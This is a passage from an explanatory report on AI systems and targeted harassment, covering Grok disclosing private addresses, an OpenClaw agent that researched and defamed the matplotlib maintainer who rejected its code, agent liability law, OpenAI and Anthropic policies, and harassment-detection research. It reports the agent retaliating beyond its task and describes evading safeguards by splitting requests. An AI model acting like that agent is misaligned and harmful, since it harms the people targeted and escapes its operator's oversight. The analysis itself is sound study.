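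Grok also gave out the home addresses of people who, unlike Portnoy, are not famous. Dupré, in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*, tested the free web version with very simple requests. Of the 33 people in the test, none of them public figures, Grok gave a correct and current home address for at least ten, according to Sherman (2026), in *Dear Chatbots*. Reporters chose the names, and 33 is a small sample, so the result does not show how often Grok would succeed with a random member of the public. But a stalker needs only one correct address, and a wrong one could lead him to someone else's home.

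Sherman connects the problem to data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information. A determined person could find many of the same addresses through them. Grok saved the searcher time and any fee, and it may also have removed a delay during which someone acting on impulse would have given up. The decision is easier for a developer here than in Dadig's case, because the user names a person and asks for a private fact about them, and few users have a good reason to ask a chatbot where a private individual lives.

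### An agent's attack on a volunteer programmer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 he closed a code change proposed by an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act through online accounts for long periods without supervision. The task was open only to human contributors, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*. Shambaugh had written it up as an exercise for beginners, which took him longer than the fix would have. The maintainers later decided the change wasn't worth making anyway.

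The agent then looked up Shambaugh's coding history and personal information and published an article of about 1,100 words on its blog. The article accused him of discrimination, insecurity and ego-driven gatekeeping and speculated about his psychological motives, according to *When Bots Byte Back*. The agent also posted a link to the article in the discussion of the rejected code.

Many readers believed the agent's false claims about Shambaugh. He estimated that a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked to its blog directly. Within days, the news site Ars Technica covered the story with quotations attributed to Shambaugh that he had never written. It later admitted that an AI tool, unrelated to the agent, had made them up.

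Shambaugh was unusually well prepared, and he wrote that "the next thousand people won't be ready". He knew at once that the author was an AI agent and not an obsessive person who might come to his house. He had already had his details removed from data brokers' sites, and he had hours free that day to write a reply.

### The operator and the personality file

With help from a reader, Shambaugh reconstructed the agent's activity from public records on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. The agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. The article appeared about 8 hours into this 59-hour stretch, and the agent posted an apology before the stretch ended.

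The person who had set up the agent later came forward anonymously. In a statement that Shambaugh published, this operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent had its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine. It set its own reminders to check for messages, find projects and submit code, and it blogged about its work so the operator could follow along. When it reported a comment from a programmer, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

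The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the article before it went online. After the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it to "act more professional". One sentence in the operator's statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". A "not" is probably missing, since the surrounding sentences are denials, but the error is awkward because the statement is the main testimony.

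OpenClaw stores an agent's personality in a text file, which the agent reads at the start of each session and can rewrite. The file for the agent MJ Rathbun described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to hold strong opinions, not to back down when it was right, and to support free speech. It also instructed the agent not to be an "asshole" and not to leak private information. The file contained none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training, so a filter searching it for malicious instructions would have found almost nothing.

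The operator did not know when the lines about free speech and not backing down had entered the file. Some passages have spelling mistakes typical of a person, and others read like AI text. Shambaugh thinks it most likely that the operator wrote some of the lines and the agent added or changed others.

### Did someone tell the agent to do it?

Shambaugh considered three explanations and gave odds for each.

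| Explanation | Evidence in favour | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted without instruction or approval | Continuous activity; research and writing too fast for a person; invented facts; a prose style unlike the operator's; an apology and no further attacks | 75% |
| The operator ordered or approved the attack | An anonymous, unverifiable witness; no records beyond GitHub; the operator could send messages at any time and waited six days to come forward | 20% |
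| A person was pretending to be an agent | No known attack of this kind before; one estimate that people posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents | 5% |

Most of the evidence in the first row shows that software wrote and posted the article. It is unlikely that a person was pretending to be the agent, since nobody works at regular intervals for 59 hours. The evidence does much less to rule out the second explanation, because an agent that works through the night could still have received one short message telling it to retaliate.

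The personality file is also weak evidence. The operator's copy matches the one on the agent's blog, apart from a few missing lines, but the operator could have written both. The agent's behaviour after the article is stronger evidence that the operator didn't order it. The agent had a large audience by then, and an operator who wanted trouble could have used it for another attack, but the agent apologised and went back to submitting code. A 75% chance that the agent acted without an order seems reasonable, though perhaps slightly high, because so much depends on the word of an anonymous person with a motive to play down their part.

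Shambaugh thinks it matters less than people assume whether the operator ordered the attack. If the operator did, then anyone can now have a named person researched and defamed cheaply and with little chance of being traced. If nobody did, then software attacked a man because he was blocking its task. A commenter on his second post objected that the difference is very important, because people who direct abuse can pass it off as a program's accident. The article does the same damage to Shambaugh either way, but the objection is right about blame, because an operator who can say "the agent did it" has an excuse unless the law holds operators responsible for what their agents do.

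### Who could have stopped it

The operator had the most control. They could have required the agent to get approval before publishing anything about a named person, or read the article and taken it down. Instead, they left the agent running for six days after the article appeared and never explained why.

An operator who gives guidance only after an incident is more responsible for it than one who "preaches restraint beforehand", though a comment from the agent's account argued the opposite. The comment also raised the question of what an operator can do to an agent beyond adding a note to its instructions. An operator can also switch the agent off. Shambaugh asked for this, and the agent's GitHub account then became inactive.

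The companies whose models the agent used were in a weaker position because the operator switched between models from several providers, so no company could see everything the agent was doing. However, a model can decline to write an article attacking a named volunteer's character without seeing everything. Shambaugh says that ChatGPT and Claude refuse such requests on their own websites. The commenter who disagreed with him doubted that these refusals mean much, because a person could get a similar article by asking for an emotional response to discrimination. An agent can also describe its task in such innocent terms.

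OpenClaw's developers could have made human approval the default for public posts, though a user could have turned it off. The code, the comments and the blog all went through GitHub's service, so GitHub could have suspended the account, but only after the article was public. Shambaugh asked GitHub to keep the account as a record. He could not prevent the article himself and could only respond to it.

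### Who acts when an agent acts?

On 4 August 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted a temporary ban on a browser assistant from the AI company Perplexity that can shop on Amazon for a user. Amazon had argued that Perplexity was accessing its site without permission, in breach of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The court disagreed, finding that on the facts before it the user, not the AI tool, accesses the site, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). The law firm ZwillGen reported that the court also held that an AI agent is not a person under the statute, and noted that there is "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for agents.

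By analogy, MJ Rathbun's operator would be the one who published the article. But the judges limited their decision to "access" under the hacking law and to this assistant's use of Amazon. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), they expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, including under tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence and defamation.

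The facts also differ. In a passage quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the court stressed that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" and relies on direction from the user. A shopper who sends the assistant to find an item on Amazon chooses the site and the task, whereas MJ Rathbun's operator, if the statement is true, did not choose Shambaugh as a target or decide on the attack.

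That difference matters particularly in criminal law because the federal cyberstalking offence, to which both Florence and Dadig pleaded guilty, requires an intent to harm, harass or intimidate someone. A careless operator may have had no such intent, and prosecutors cannot charge an AI agent. A target in Shambaugh's position would probably have to sue the operator for negligence or defamation, and would first have to find out who the operator was.

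## What do AI companies' rules allow their models to say or show about a named person?

OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid people to use their models to harass someone. OpenAI's rules still allow some harsh writing about real people. A user can ask ChatGPT for a cutting joke about someone, but the model should refuse to give out that person's private phone number, even if the number is already online.

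### Rules for users and rules for models

Each company publishes one set of rules for its customers and another for its models. The rules for customers, usually called a usage policy, set out what people may do with the product, and people who break them can lose their accounts. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs to its models, including through another company's product. For example, it binds users of a dating app built on Anthropic's model Claude, even if they have never read it. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, summarizes the version dated 15 September 2025 in *Anthropic Usage Policy*. According to that summary, the penalties range from slower service to permanent loss of the account.

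OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe how the companies' models should answer, and both companies use these documents in training. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives a reason for having a separate usage policy as well: some violations depend on what people do with a text after the model produces it. A model that drafts an angry letter can't detect whether the user will send it once or forty times. OpenAI has to deal with such cases in other ways, such as monitoring accounts or responding to reports.

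OpenAI gives each rule in the Model Spec a level of authority. Root rules are fixed, and no instruction in a conversation can override them. Only OpenAI can vary system rules. Businesses that build on the model can switch off developer-level defaults, and users can switch off user-level defaults by explicitly telling the model to. Even a hint in the conversation can override a guideline.

A rule's level, which determines who can override it, can matter as much as its wording to the person a request is about. The 27 October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec put its privacy rule at root level and its rule against abuse at user level. A user could therefore instruct the model to be insulting but not to disclose a private phone number.

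OpenAI has revised the document since then, most recently on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The new edition is based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says that care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. Those people should include the person a user is writing about as well as the user.

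The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new edition similar to the previous one in philosophy and practice. Users can still override user-level rules, and root rules now put more emphasis on preventing exposure of private personal information. The examples in the October 2025 edition are therefore probably still a reasonable guide to OpenAI's approach, though not to its exact current wording.

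Some of the changes concern AI agents. The model should not get around a prohibition by delegating the task, and it should treat the side effects of its actions as real even if the task looks like a test. But OpenAI moved its rule on controlling side effects, which would include an article like the one attacking Shambaugh if an agent produced it during a coding task, from root level to user level. Mowshowitz regretted this move. On paper, a user can now waive that rule, although the bans on harassment and on exposing private information would still apply.

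Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company moved away from training Claude on a simple list of rules in January 2026. *Claude’s Constitution* is the final authority on how Anthropic wants its general-access models to behave, though some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. More specific guidelines supplement it on subjects such as medical advice and cybersecurity. Anthropic wants Claude to show "skill, judgment, nuance, and sensitivity" in real decisions.

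Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe.

### Insults, harassment and threats

OpenAI's usage policies ban "threats, intimidation, harassment, or defamation" in a single line, without defining them. An archived version of Anthropic's policy, which may differ from the current text, is more specific. It bars people from using Anthropic's products to shame, humiliate, bully or harass individuals, to celebrate their suffering, or to coordinate harassment. When it revised the policy in September 2025, Anthropic (2025) cited "scaled abuse" among the new risks from AI agents. The section it added covers attacks on computers and networks, so the general rules would still apply to an agent that attacks a person's reputation.

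OpenAI's model should not add abuse that the user didn't ask for. In one of the 2025 examples, a user complains that a colleague types slowly. The model should sympathise, and a sarcastic remark about the colleague counts as a violation. But when a short, balding computer science professor asks for a roast (a string of comic insults), the model should provide it.

The professor is the target of his own request, so he clearly agrees to it. In another of OpenAI's examples, the target is absent. A user who taunts a child at school for being gay asks for new ideas, and the model should decline. OpenAI lists this example under hateful content about protected groups, which is a root rule. If the taunts were about the child's ears, that rule would not apply, and the rule against abuse makes an exception for explicit instructions. OpenAI's usage policies would still forbid the taunts, because they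 ban harassment and the shaming of minors for their appearance. A model might well refuse anyway, but under the rules as written, the child's protection would depend on OpenAI noticing what the user is doing.

OpenAI is stricter about political persuasion. If a user asks for a letter that plays on a named neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, the model should refuse, even if the letter would contain no insults. It should offer a persuasive letter without the personal targeting instead.

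The 2026 edition also covers messages that a user may later regret. OpenAI's example, quoted by Mowshowitz, is an angry email. The model can point out consequences the user has overlooked, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually want as the user's decision. This could stop some impulsive abuse, but it offers little protection against someone who has thought about the message and still wants to hurt the recipient.

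OpenAI also bans users from evaluating or classifying people by their social behaviour or personal traits. That wording seems to cover the scored psychological reports in Jane Doe's lawsuit. It could also cover an ordinary request for advice about a difficult boss, so OpenAI presumably enforces the ban more narrowly than its wording allows.

OpenAI says that if it detects someone trying to use its tools to plan or carry out a violent attack, it takes action that can include cutting off their access.

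### Accusations without proof

OpenAI forbids users to defame people but does not tell them how much evidence an accusation needs. Its 2025 Model Spec treats inaccurate and damaging information about a person mainly as an error in carrying out a task, with remedies that include avoiding factual mistakes and expressing uncertainty. These are sensible precautions against a model inventing a criminal conviction, but they help less when a user supplies the accusation and asks the model to write it up, because the model may have nothing to check it against.

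The archived Anthropic policy banned people from creating and spreading "deceptive or misleading information" about a person. An unproven accusation may be neither deceptive nor misleading. For example, a tenant who says her landlord entered her flat without permission may be telling the truth even though no court has heard the case. Someone who invents the same story would break the rule, but their request could look identical to hers.

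### Private details and strangers' faces

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its model should refuse to give out anyone's private or sensitive details, including details that a search would turn up. Whether a detail counts as private depends partly on the context. The model should give the office number of Toronto's mayor but not her personal mobile number. It can list estate agents with their contact details, because they advertise for customers, but it should not compile the home addresses of a company's employees.

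A home address on a data broker's website would normally fall under this rule. Anthropic's wording, as ConductAtlas reproduces it, prohibits users from misusing or collecting private information without permission, and its examples include "non-public contact details". It is debatable whether an address that anyone can buy is non-public. OpenAI's wording avoids that question, and Grok's disclosures show why that matters.

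An exception applies when the user already has the information. In another 2025 example, the model should comply when a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers. OpenAI reasons that the model adds little risk by rearranging what a person already has, and that many other tools can do the same. This reasoning is convincing for a class reunion but weaker for a stalker's notes, because turning scattered observations into a timetable may be what makes them dangerous.

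OpenAI also wants its model to take care when it acts on private data. For example, if a user asks it to analyse customer feedback and publish a summary on a blog, the model should propose removing identifying details and showing the user a draft before posting.

The usage policies ban facial recognition databases built without consent and the real-time identification of people in public spaces. Neither ban covers a man who photographs a woman on a train and later asks a chatbot who she is, but his request would fall under the general ban on attempts to compromise other people's privacy. Anthropic's wording covers his request more directly because it lists facial recognition as private biometric data.

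### Sexual images and consent to a likeness

OpenAI's usage policies ban non-consensual intimate content. In the 2025 Model Spec, the company said it was exploring ways to allow erotica for adults while keeping a "hard line" against sexual deepfakes and revenge porn. These rules clearly ban a fake nude of a real woman, but it is harder to tell whether they ban a picture that puts her in a swimsuit, because the usage policies don't define "intimate".

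The restriction X announced in January 2026 avoids this problem by naming revealing clothing such as bikinis. But people will look for garments that aren't on the list, and Grok continued to put women in leotards.

Another solution is to require a real person's explicit consent for any edit to a picture of them, as OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) did in July 2025. Under this rule, nobody has to decide whether a swimsuit is intimate. But it would also stop users from brightening a wedding photo until every guest in it had agreed. Few people would ask every guest, and no company could check that they had.

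The 2026 usage policies contain a narrower consent rule, which prohibits using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". This allows an obvious cartoon of a prime minister but not a realistic fake of her resigning. The rule works poorly for sexual images, which do harm even when they fool nobody, so the separate ban on intimate content has to cover them.

OpenAI has stricter rules for voices. Its terms for a tool that creates synthetic voices from written descriptions forbid reproducing anyone's voice without express consent and all necessary rights. OpenAI also requires customers to disclose that the speech is AI-generated. A listener on the telephone has no picture to examine, which may justify the stricter rules.

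Video apps can build consent into the product. Dig.watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* reports that OpenAI described controls over the use of people's likenesses in its Sora app in a note of 23 March 2026. Every Sora video also carried visible and invisible signs of its origin and metadata in the C2PA format, a standard for recording where a file came from. These labels help viewers recognise a fake, but they don't establish that the person in it agreed to appear.

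The American attorneys general proposed that X add a setting to block Grok's edits, which would protect people who posted the photo themselves. It would not help a woman whose former boyfriend posts a photo of her, because he would control the setting. A rule that requires the consent of the person shown would protect her, but only if the company asks for better evidence of consent than the uploader's word.

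### Complaints from people who are not customers

The person in a picture or a text often has no account with the company and has never seen the conversation that produced it. In its usage policies, OpenAI promises "a simple way to report misuse". Anyone who thinks the company has enforced its rules wrongly can also appeal, though this seems meant for users who have lost access. The policies set no deadline for answering a report and do not mention telling the target what the company decided. For example, Doe says in her complaint that she received one sympathetic reply and then heard nothing more.

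Anthropic accepts reports of harmful or inaccurate output by email or through a thumbs-down button in the product, according to ConductAtlas. Someone who isn't part of the conversation can use only the email address. A target of harassment may also have to prove that the text came from Claude, since the user who could confirm it has good reason not to.

### Six requests under the written rules

The table applies the rules to six invented requests. The column on OpenAI's model uses the 2025 Model Spec, and the Anthropic column uses the archived policy and the wording from ConductAtlas. "Judgement" means that the text supports more than one answer or that the answer depends on facts the company may not have.

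| Request | OpenAI's rules for users | OpenAI's rules for its model | Anthropic's rules for users |
|---|---|---|---|
| A satirical poem about a minister | No specific rule on satire; not allowed as political campaigning | Allowed if the user asks for mockery | Judgement: satire often sets out to humiliate |
| A harsh review of a named local builder | Allowed unless it is defamatory | Allowed, with care over facts | Allowed unless it is misleading |
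| A swimsuit edit of a colleague's photo | Not allowed without explicit consent, under the 2025 image guidance | Judgement: a swimsuit may not count as sexual content | Not allowed if the aim is to humiliate or harass |
| A list of a former partner's routines | Not allowed without the partner's authorisation | Refuse to look them up; judgement if the user supplies them | Not allowed if it involves collecting private information without permission |
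| A summary of a named person's criminal record | Judgement: no specific rule on criminal records | Allowed for public figures if generally public and unlikely to cause harm; otherwise judgement | Judgement; not allowed if it is misleading |
| An insulting roast of a friend | Judgement: a joke or harassment, depending on the friend | Allowed if it avoids protected characteristics | Judgement: the friend may find it funny or humiliating |

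Claude's response to most of these requests would depend on its judgement, because the constitution is not a list of permitted and forbidden topics.

The builder's review is the most ordinary request and one of the hardest to check, because the AI company sees the same words whether the complaint is true or made up. "He left the roof leaking and stopped answering my calls" is useful to other customers if it is true, but it could put the builder out of business if a competitor invented it.

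Accurate information about a person's criminal record can still do unjustified harm. A voter has a good reason to ask about a candidate's fraud conviction, but a summary of a shop assistant's conviction for theft at 19 may serve only a neighbour's curiosity. OpenAI bans predicting solely from someone's traits or a profile whether they will commit a crime, but that rule does not cover reporting what a court has already decided.

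### The dispute over satire, journalism and victims' accounts

Banning a whole category of content is the simplest approach. Users can understand it, and a company can test whether its model complies. It works well for sexual deepfakes, because hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to make a non-consensual sexual picture of a real person. A ban on discussing alleged crimes by named people would block many more legitimate uses. The model could not help a court reporter, a historian or a woman describing an assault by a man who has not been charged.

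Privacy rules can also block journalism. OpenAI forbids users to aggregate or profile people's private information without authorisation, but a reporter investigating a private landlord for fraud has to do something very similar, probably without the landlord's authorisation. The usage policies contain no exemption for journalism, although OpenAI may grant approved partners exceptions case by case. A large newspaper might get one, but a freelance reporter or a tenants' group probably would not.

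The 2025 Model Spec allows for news and education in its rules on sexual and extremist content. Its privacy rule instead allows the model to provide information about public figures if it is generally public and unlikely to cause harm. This protects a lot of political reporting, but it does less for reporting on people who have power over others without a public profile. The usage policies don't mention public figures.

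A company that treats public figures differently also has to decide who counts as one. The mayor of Toronto clearly does, but Stancil and Shambaugh are harder to classify. A sensible rule would let a model criticize Shambaugh's decision on a code change but not speculate about his psychology. Such a rule would depend on what the text is about as well as on the person's status.

Requiring consent makes much more sense for pictures than for words, because people usually have a strong claim to decide whether others may digitally undress them in a photograph but almost none to control criticism. Politicians would rarely agree to be satirised, so a consent rule that covered all depictions would prevent most satire of them. OpenAI's authenticity test allows caricature but excludes realistic parody unless viewers can tell that it is fake. That restriction seems reasonable, since a clear label would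 often be enough.

Victims' own accounts are the hardest case for broad rules. A victim may need to name someone, repeat threats and describe sexual violence, all of which resemble abusive content. The 2025 Model Spec offers a partial answer in its rule that the model should translate, summarise or correct sensitive text that the user provides, without adding to it. A woman could write her own account and have the model improve it for the police. Someone making a false accusation could get the same help, and better writing would make the accusation more believable. The exception is still worth having, because without it the model would be most likely to refuse the people who most need help with a difficult document.

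OpenAI made a broader case for permissive rules when it revised the Model Spec in February 2025, writing that people should be able to "explore, debate, and create without arbitrary restrictions". It also wants its models to follow the chain of command "even when some people might disagree with the result in a particular case", because, it wrote, it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom. A model that followed only the instructions it approved of would give its developer great influence over what people can write. This argument is strong for opinions about ministers but weaker for requests about a private person, whose autonomy is also at stake and who has no place in the chain of command.

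Judging each request by its purpose seems to avoid many of these problems, since the reporter and the stalker want the same information for different reasons. Under the 2025 Model Spec, the model should refuse if the user reveals an illicit purpose, even if it would have given the same information to someone else. If the purpose is unclear and no other rule applies, the model should assume good intentions, and it should never ask about them in order to decide whether to refuse. This spares honest users questions about their motives, which dishonest users would answer with a lie. But a man who wants to frighten his former partner may still get the timetable he asks for if he doesn't reveal why he wants it.

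Anthropic leaves more to the model's judgement, which lets the model take account of details that no rule anticipated but makes the outcome harder to predict. OpenAI gives predictability as a reason for writing down defaults, but written defaults help only if they settle the difficult cases. Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples in the 2026 edition because several considerations all support the same obvious answer, so the examples don't teach the model what to do when considerations conflict.

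## Why is it hard for an AI system to recognise that someone is being targeted?

Before an AI system can apply a rule about harassment, it has to recognise that a request concerns a real person and could harm them. The wording of the request often doesn't make either clear. The system has to make several separate judgments, and a mistake in any of them can let abuse through or block an honest user.

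| Judgment | Evidence the system may have | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a real person? | A name, a photo, realistic details | Proof that a character in a story isn't someone the user knows |
| Which person? | A job, employer or town in the request | A sure way to separate people who share a name |
| Private individual or public figure? | News coverage, an official title | Whether the topic concerns the person's public role |
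| Is the claim false? | Court records, news reports | Any record of most private events |
| Did the person consent? | The user's word | An answer from the person |
| What will the user do with the result? | Stated reasons, tone, earlier messages | The user's real purpose, and anything that happens after the chat |
| Is this one act or part of a campaign? | The current conversation, perhaps earlier ones | Activity on other accounts, on other services and offline |

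### Finding the person in the text

Language models sometimes fail to notice that a word is somebody's name. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025) collected more than 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, a company, a mineral or something else, such as Albanir, a rare Brazilian name that resembles Albania. They put each name into short texts that would make sense whether it referred to a person or a thing. Across 12 models, the share of these names recognised as human was 20–40% lower than for popular American first names. Even the strongest models missed up to a fifth of the unusual names on average.

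The researchers chose these names and texts to be confusing, so most people's names would be easier to spot. But a safeguard that depends on spotting names will protect a woman called Williams better than one called Albanir, whose name is harder to recognise.

A name can belong to both a person and a business. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which studied when language models name individuals in their answers, found that 249 of 1,876 apparent personal names were names of firms. In Ireland the share was almost half. If a builder trades under his own name, a harsh review of the firm is also a statement about him, and nothing in the text separates criticism of the firm from criticism of the man.

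When several people share a name, a true statement about one of them can be false and damaging if it is applied to another. A model can ask which person the user means, but models differ in how readily they ask. In *Who Gets Named*, GPT-5.6 Sol withheld its answer to 66 of 105 Irish queries until the user cleared up an ambiguity. The other three models answered anyway, and some answered about Ohio, presumably because it also has a Dublin. Asking helps an honest user identify the right person, but it may also prompt a stalker to supply details that make a search more accurate.

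Many requests don't name the target. "My ex", "the redhead in 4B" and a school nickname all refer to real people, but a filter that looks for names would miss them. A capable model could often work out who they are. When Lermen and colleagues tested their agent on descriptions of 33 scientists, drawn from partly redacted interviews about their research, it appears to have identified nine correctly and two wrongly. A company could run the same kind of search on every request to check whether a description fits a real person, but this would mean identifying the people it was trying to protect.

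Photos without names pose a similar problem, because a model can't determine from the image alone whether a face belongs to the user, a neighbour or no real person. Matching the face against a database might identify the person, but that would require the kind of facial recognition system that OpenAI forbids its users to build without people's consent. Image generators have other safeguards that don't depend on identifying people.

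### Insults that outsiders miss

Some abuse is hard to recognise without knowing the slang it uses. In some French online communities, people use "Suédois" (Swedes) as a sarcastic term for people of North African or Middle Eastern descent, partly to get past filters. *ToxiFrench* (2025) includes a comment about "teachers and Swedes" that GPT-4o-mini interpreted as a remark about prices. A human moderator who didn't know the slang would probably have made the same mistake.

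Some words change meaning with the setting. *Explain the Flag* (2026) gives the example of a Greek word that means "sister" or "nun" but is also an insult for a gay man. A filter would miss the insult unless it blocked the word, which would interfere with ordinary talk about families.

Models can get better at recognising coded language if they are told how it works. *IYKYK* (2025), a study of extremist slang, describes an earlier experiment in which a model explained antisemitic code words better when the prompt explained what an antisemitic code word is. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of the ways people disguise meaning and tested them on 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky. The list improved detection, but more for some models than for others.

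These methods suit codes that thousands of people use, but a code about one person may have only a dozen users. Suppose a class mocks a girl for being sick on a school ferry trip. A classmate who asks a chatbot to write her a cheerful birthday poem with plenty of boats in it will probably get one, and everyone in the class will recognise the taunt. No list of slang could include that joke, and the girl may be the only person with a reason to report it.

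Research also covers some languages and kinds of abuse far better than others. According to *Cyberbullying Governance on Social Media* (2026), existing datasets contain little material in less widely used languages and dialects, which makes detectors trained on them less reliable in practice. *Guardians and Offenders*, which reviewed 372 studies of language models and harmful content, found that researchers had studied online harassment less than slurs, stereotypes and profanity, which are easier to label.

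### Status, truth and consent

A model with web search can usually tell that a senator is a public figure. It has more trouble with people who became known because others attacked them. A pile-on generates posts and sometimes news stories, so a system that measured fame by search results would give a private individual less protection the more people harassed her.

Search is also of limited use for checking whether an accusation is true. It may turn up a fraud conviction, but most accusations between former partners, colleagues and neighbours leave no public record, whether or not they are true.

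Consent is even harder to recognise, because a picture can't show whether the person in it agreed to how it is being used. A woman may have agreed to pose for a photo but not to let anyone edit it, or she may have agreed last year and since changed her mind. The user can tell the system that she agreed, but a dishonest user would say the same thing.

### One request from four people

Suppose someone asks a chatbot with web search to collect everything that Nora Vexley, an invented nurse, has posted about her employer, with dates and links. At least four people might send that request:

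- Vexley herself is preparing a complaint about unsafe staffing and wants to find what she wrote at the time.
- A journalist investigating the hospital wants to check whether her account has stayed the same.
- A recruiter wants to know whether she criticises employers in public.
- A man she stopped seeing wants to learn when she works and to find something he can send to her manager.

All four could type the same words and want the same list. The journalist could use her complaints about night shifts as evidence of short staffing, while the stalker could use them to work out when she walks to her car in the dark.

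This kind of research takes little effort. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that profiles people from a name and an affiliation, and tested it on 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part. With one model it found about 96 facts per person, 93% of them correct, whereas human experts found about 15. Academics leave unusually good records online, so a nurse would probably be harder to profile. The researchers list both harassment and headhunting among the motives for such profiling.

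Chen and colleagues also measured how often ordinary AI products refused to profile someone. The five products tested with a simple web search always complied, while a more elaborate research tool running on Gemini 2.5 Pro always refused. None of them distinguished one requester from another, so the tool that always refused would have stopped both the stalker and Vexley. The tests used 2025 models, and newer ones may behave differently.

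People also disagree about when looking into someone invades their privacy. Chen and colleagues asked 60 participants whether investigating someone's public information invades that person's privacy, and the answers ranged from "not an invasion" to "severe invasion". The recruiter may see a routine check where Vexley sees an intrusion that could lose her a job.

A user's explanation of their purpose may not help, because the stalker can say that he is a journalist. Anthropic accepts that Claude usually can't verify such claims, but still wants Claude to consider them. A stated reason can make a harmless reading more or less likely, and someone who lies to get help takes on part of the responsibility for the harm. Assigning blame this way is fair, but it doesn't protect Vexley.

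Anthropic suggests imagining that 1,000 different users sent the same message and choosing the response that works best across all of them. Some help is so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if one user in a million would misuse it, while other help is fine even if most users mean harm. Claude can't tell who sent a particular message, but this exercise lets it estimate what kinds of people would send it. The estimate is less reliable when the message is about a private individual. Thousands of people with ordinary motives ask about a senator, but hardly anyone wants everything a particular nurse has written, and those who do mostly know her, so the share with a personal grudge could be high.

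*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers had a model grade users' intent as definitely benign, unclear or definitely malicious. The request about Vexley belongs in the unclear category, whoever sends it.

Models also struggle when the wording does contain clues. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 115 sets of requests, each presenting the same task in a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version. A model passed a set only if it answered all three versions safely. Hate and harassment was one of the two subject areas with the best results, and privacy and data misuse was one of the two with the worst. This is bad for Vexley, because a request to collect her posts contains no insult and looks like a question of privacy. Slightly rewording an ambiguous request could also change whether the answer was safe, so a stalker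 who is refused has reason to try again. AI models wrote and graded most of this test, although human annotators checked the requests.

### Harm spread over several requests

In England and Wales, harassment requires a "course of conduct" on at least two occasions, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance *Stalking or Harassment*. Prosecutors look at the whole pattern, including apparently loving acts such as gifts or apologies. The service's *Controlling or Coercive Behaviour in an Intimate or Family Relationship* adds that each incident may seem innocent on its own.

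A chatbot often has information about only one of the incidents. The man targeting Vexley could ask on Monday how hospitals schedule night shifts, on Thursday where staff near a certain hospital usually park, and the following week for help writing a warm apology to an old friend. He could use a second account to collect her posts and another company's image generator to edit her photo. Any of these requests could come from a harmless user, and no single company would receive them all.

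Researchers have exploited this weakness. Lermen and colleagues describe an earlier study that got past a model's safeguards by splitting the identification of anonymous scientists into harmless-looking tasks, and recovered six of 24 identities. Their own method uses summarising, searching and ranking, which millions of people ask models to do every day, and they are pessimistic that AI companies can detect this kind of misuse. Anthropic hopes that thinking in terms of policies will help Claude when users split up a harmful task, but Claude can only connect requests that it has access to.

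Social media companies have better evidence than AI companies of campaigns that involve many people. As *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (2026) explains, they usually look for accounts that behave too similarly for it to be a coincidence, for example by posting the same link or replying to the same person almost simultaneously. An AI company that helps one of those accounts write one reply has no such pattern to examine.

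An AI system needs context to tell who is attacking whom, even when it has all the public posts. *The Chilling* (Wang, Umashankar and colleagues, 2025) studied replies to journalists on Twitter, focusing on attacks against women. Its model classified each reply as coming from an attacker, a supporter or a bystander, using the reply's place in the whole tree of replies. About a third of the attackers and supporters attacked each other. A vicious reply under a journalist's post may therefore come from someone defending her, and a detector that processed that reply alone could mistake the defender for an attacker.

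### Detecting harassment in private messages

Private messages are closer than public posts to what a chatbot sees. For *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging*, Lu, Ishfaq and colleagues (2025) obtained 80,053 Instagram direct messages from 26 volunteers aged 12 to 18, some of them at risk of suicide. Two people independently labelled each of 14,604 messages after reading the ten messages before it, and a third settled any disagreements. The researchers set aside messages the volunteers had written, along with three they had used as examples for the model. That left 7,525 messages, of which 40 were harassment.

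Their detector used a language model, Llama 4 Scout, in two stages. The first stage classified each message as harassment or not, using the 50 messages before it as context. The second stage rechecked the flagged messages more cautiously. The researchers compared this detector with a standard toxicity classifier and with a group of 30 classifiers that voted on each message.

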